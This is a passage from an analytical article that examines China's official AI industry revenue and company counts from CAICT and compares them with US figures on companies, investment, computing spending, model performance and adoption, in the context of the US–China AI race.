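The dates also suggest that most of the increase did not come from a wave of new companies. The official count had reached nearly 4,000 by February 2023, so about 70 percent of the five-year increase came before the boom in generative AI could have produced many companies. About 51 percent of CINGAI's 4,311 companies, or nearly 2,200, were founded from 2012 to 2018. That is more than the 1,454 that the 2021 report counted for 2020, so hundreds of the companies that later lists added must have already existed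 in 2020, either working in other fields or not yet on the list.

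## How the figures are used in arguments about a US–China AI race

Most publications that repeat the official figures report them as business news. Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) attributed the totals for 2025 to the industry minister and reported his view that AI had become a powerful driver of economic development. A few days later, the Beijing office of Italy's trade agency repeated the totals in its *Newsletter Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* (2026), crediting "officials" and Xinhua. Gulf Times' *China home to 15% of the world's AI companies* attributed a count of 5,100 companies to CAICT and put China's share of the world total in the headline.

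Chinese state media sometimes set the totals beside world rankings. In July 2025 China Daily ran the headline "China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models". China ranked first by the number of models released, with 1,509 of 3,755, but the same article gave it 5,100 of the world's 35,000 AI companies, or about 15 percent. Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026) covers a government report that credits China with 60 percent of the world's AI patents. Two sentences later, the article puts the core industry's size at 1.2 trillion yuan without a figure for any other country, so a reader could easily take that for another world lead.

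Shao (2026), in *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望*, a presentation on a Japan Science and Technology Agency website, concludes that China now drives the world's AI development alongside the United States. Shao cites CAICT for the industry's size of 1.2 trillion yuan and marks the figure as preliminary. Shao calculates growth of 33 percent from two rounded totals, while CAICT gives 40 percent. Shao also ranks 2025 second only to 2023 for growth, but reports at the time put growth in 2023 at 13.9 percent. Shao probably joined an older estimate for 2022 to CAICT's higher series, which would make the gap between the two series look like rapid growth in 2023.

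Americans seem to rarely use the totals when arguing about the race, because their arguments mostly rest on chips, models and money. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee on competition with China, Mahmood (2026) argues that China's ambitions exceed its abilities because it is weak in capital, talent and semiconductors. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, who pointed to China's demand for American-designed chips, and Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, who expected the winner to be whoever has the best models and infrastructure.

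Xu Tianyi (2025) also compares the two countries without using the official totals in *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, a report for the Bank of China's research institute. Xu instead uses benchmark scores, chip supply, prices and user numbers, and concludes that the United States still leads in producing top models and in making money from them.

### Is China growing faster than everyone else?

The totals can support the view that China is a large and fast-growing rival, even if the amounts are wrong. If CAICT overstates the industry by the same proportion every year, the growth rate is still correct. CAICT's series grew by 75 percent from 2023 to 2025, and revenue from models and frameworks almost tripled in 2025. Chinese companies achieved this growth despite limited access to advanced chips.

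But the rest of the world was growing too. Statista, a market-data company, puts the world AI market at $138.4 billion in 2023 and $244.2 billion in 2025 (reproduced by Japan's communications ministry, 2026). That is a rise of 76 percent, almost the same as China's. The match is partly luck, since the 2025 figure is a forecast and Statista must define AI quite differently from CAICT. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think China was gaining ground.

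CAICT also counts AI companies worldwide. China Daily (2024) and *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) reported CAICT's figures for the United States.

| Date of CAICT's count | World | United States | China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | nearly 30,000 | about 10,200 (34%) | about 4,500 | 15% |
| July 2025 | over 35,000 | – | over 5,100 | about 15% |
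| September 2025 (announced that month) | about 35,300 (implied) | – | over 5,300 | 15% |
| September 2025 (later report) | 37,664 | 13,725 (36%) | 6,003 | 16% |
| June 2026 | about 44,000 (implied) | – | over 6,600 | 15% |

China's count rose by a quarter between the September 2025 announcement and June 2026, but its share of the world total stayed at 15 percent, so CAICT must have added foreign companies at about the same rate. The world total rose by almost 9,000 in those nine months, and many of the additions were probably existing companies that CAICT had not listed before.

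Even the increase of a quarter is uncertain, because CAICT has given two counts for September 2025. Its January 2026 research report dates the figure of over 6,000 to the end of 2025, so the later report may have the wrong month, or CAICT may have revised its list. If 6,003 is right for September, China's count had grown only 10 percent by June 2026, and its share of the world total had fallen slightly.

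The first row also helps trace the best-known company count. Fifteen percent of nearly 30,000 is about 4,500, which matches the official count for March 2024, so CAICT was almost certainly the source.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The same counts can support the opposite view, that China is well behind. CAICT's later report lists 2.3 American companies for every Chinese one, and other organizations find a wider gap. *The U.S. reigns supreme in AI startups* (Jason Ma, 2024) cites S&P Global, a financial data company, which counted AI companies founded between 2013 and 2023. Stanford University's annual AI Index counts newly funded companies, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the Index's country figures for 2024.

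| Count | United States | China | US companies per Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT: all AI companies, September 2025 | 13,725 | 6,003 | 2.3 |
| S&P Global: founded 2013–2023 | 5,509 | 1,446 | 3.8 |
| AI Index: newly funded in 2024 | 1,073 | 98 | 10.9 |

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* counts 1,953 newly funded American AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country, which implies that China had fewer than 196.

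The AI Index's ratio of 11 to 1 is so high partly because of which companies the index counts. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), the index's compilers search company descriptions and websites for keywords and include only companies that raised more than $1.5 million. This excludes Chinese companies funded by their own sales or by a parent company. The ratio therefore reflects the two countries' venture capital markets more than the number of companies working on AI.

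A lead in the number of companies may not mean much. China Daily reported that just over 300 listed companies earn about 70 percent of the Chinese AI industry's revenue. If that share applies to CAICT's total for 2024, the other 4,800 companies earned about 270 billion yuan, or an average of roughly 57 million yuan ($8 million) each. The United States could have thousands more companies of that size without being much stronger in AI.

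Revenue would be a better basis for comparison, but no US agency appears to publish an AI industry revenue figure to compare with China's. US AI sales are spread across the figures for software, cloud services, chips and advertising.

Combining Chinese and foreign sources does not solve the problem. CAICT's 1.2 trillion yuan is about $177 billion, or 72 percent of Statista's figure for the world market in 2025. Yet the CAICT report that Tong describes gives China only 10.6 percent of the world market and the United States 18.5 percent. Those shares probably refer to Statista's total, since the report also uses Statista's forecasts. If so, the Chinese market was worth about $26 billion, and CAICT's total for the Chinese industry is almost seven times that. Part of the difference may be that a market figure covers what customers in a country buy, while an industry figure covers what its companies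 sell, including exports. But most of it must come from CAICT's definition of AI, which includes products such as phones and cars.

### Chinese models and American laboratories

A narrower comparison would be between the revenue of CAICT's models-and-frameworks segment, about 91 billion yuan ($13 billion) in 2025, and that of OpenAI and Anthropic. This would exclude the phones and cars, but the categories still do not match. By Xu's figures, about 60 percent of revenue from large models in the United States comes from subscriptions, and about 30 percent from fees for access by other companies' software. CAICT may count chatbot subscriptions as applications. If so, comparing the segment with the two companies' full revenue would make the Chinese side look too small.

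Chinese developers also charge much less. Xu compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at $75 per million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes), with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, at 2.4 yuan. GPT-4.5 was therefore more than 200 times as expensive. The example is extreme, because GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as OpenAI's own GPT-4o. But GPT-4o still cost about seven times as much as Qwen-Max, so at those 2025 prices Alibaba would have had to process about seven times as much text as OpenAI to earn the same amount. Many Chinese developers also release models that anyone can download and run for free. A revenue gap would therefore partly reflect prices rather than the quality or use of the models.

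### A contest over adoption

Some analysts doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to the same House committee, argued that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly describes a Chinese focus on efficient models, adoption and integration. On this view, the official total is useful because most of it comes from applications, including many everyday products such as phones, which count the same whether the model inside is modest or the best in the world.

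The total reveals little about the most capable models, as this reading holds, but it is also a weak measure of adoption. A steel mill that runs a free Chinese model on computers it already owns adds nothing to the total, because it only uses AI. The total does include the full price of a new server, even if nobody uses it. Recent growth does not fit this reading very well either, since the share of applications fell from 62 to 55 percent in 2025, while computing and other infrastructure grew much faster.

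The volume of text that models process is a more direct measure of use. In its January 2026 report, CAICT put the daily volume in October 2025 at 30 trillion tokens for Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and 42 trillion for Google. Both figures came from company executives and cover only one provider in each country, but they suggest that the gap in use may be much smaller than the gap in investment.

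### Measures that bear more directly on who leads

The American lead looks clearest in computing power. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, nearly four times the Chinese AI industry's 2025 revenue on CAICT's broad definition. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies average more than $160 billion each. Spending is only a proxy for computing power, since prices differ and some of the money goes on land and buildings, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

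The gap in model performance is much narrower. In March 2026 the best American model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI. That figure describes a single month, and the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The United States also released more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, according to Stanford HAI's chapter on research.

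Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese figure probably understates spending because it leaves out government guidance funds, which invest state money in companies. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, these funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which makes the true gap considerably smaller. Even if the funds had spent the whole amount in the last ten of those years and kept up that pace in 2025, China's total for 2025 would be about $31 billion, and the United States would still have invested about nine times as much.

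Adoption is harder to compare because the Chinese figure covers major manufacturers, while the US figure covers individuals. In March 2026 the Chinese industry minister said that more than 30 percent of major manufacturers used AI, according to ITA's summary of a Xinhua report. Stanford HAI puts the share of Americans who use generative AI at 28.3 percent, the 24th highest in the world.
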